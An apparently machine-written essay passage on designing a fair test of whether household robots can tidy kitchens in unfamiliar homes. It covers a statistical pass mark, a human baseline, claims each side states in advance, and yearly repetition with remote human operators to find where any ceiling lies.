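The pass mark of 54 would exclude most mediocre robots while letting most good ones through. A robot that succeeds in 95% of homes on average would reach it about 97% of the time, while one that succeeds in 80% would reach it only about 3% of the time. But if ten companies each entered one of these weaker robots, the chance that at least one passed by luck would be 27%. The second round cuts that chance to about 1%, and the better robot would still pass both rounds 94% of the time.

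Before any robot tries the job, the organiser should also send people who have never seen the homes to do it on the same terms. If they managed only 50 homes out of 60, the pass mark should drop to 50, because a test that people fail can't show whether robots match them. Every attempt would count, including those where the robot failed to get through the front door, and the organiser would publish all the films.

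Both sides would have to say beforehand what they would concede. Smith might agree that a pass would refute his claim about open environments. If he says instead that tidying a kitchen isn't open enough, he should name a sufficiently open task before the robot succeeds. The robot's makers should say how many years of failure would persuade them to abandon their method. They need not agree to give up on intelligent machines, since one company's failures could never justify that.

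Repeating the test every year in new homes would make the failures more informative. If the best robot managed 5 homes in the first year, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, it would still be failing the test but would show no sign of a plateau. If instead robots with different hands, sensors and ways of learning all stuck at about 30 homes for ten years, however much their makers spent, the organiser could let skilled people steer the same robots from another room. If these operators managed 55 homes, the robots' bodies would be good enough, and any ceiling would have to be in the software.
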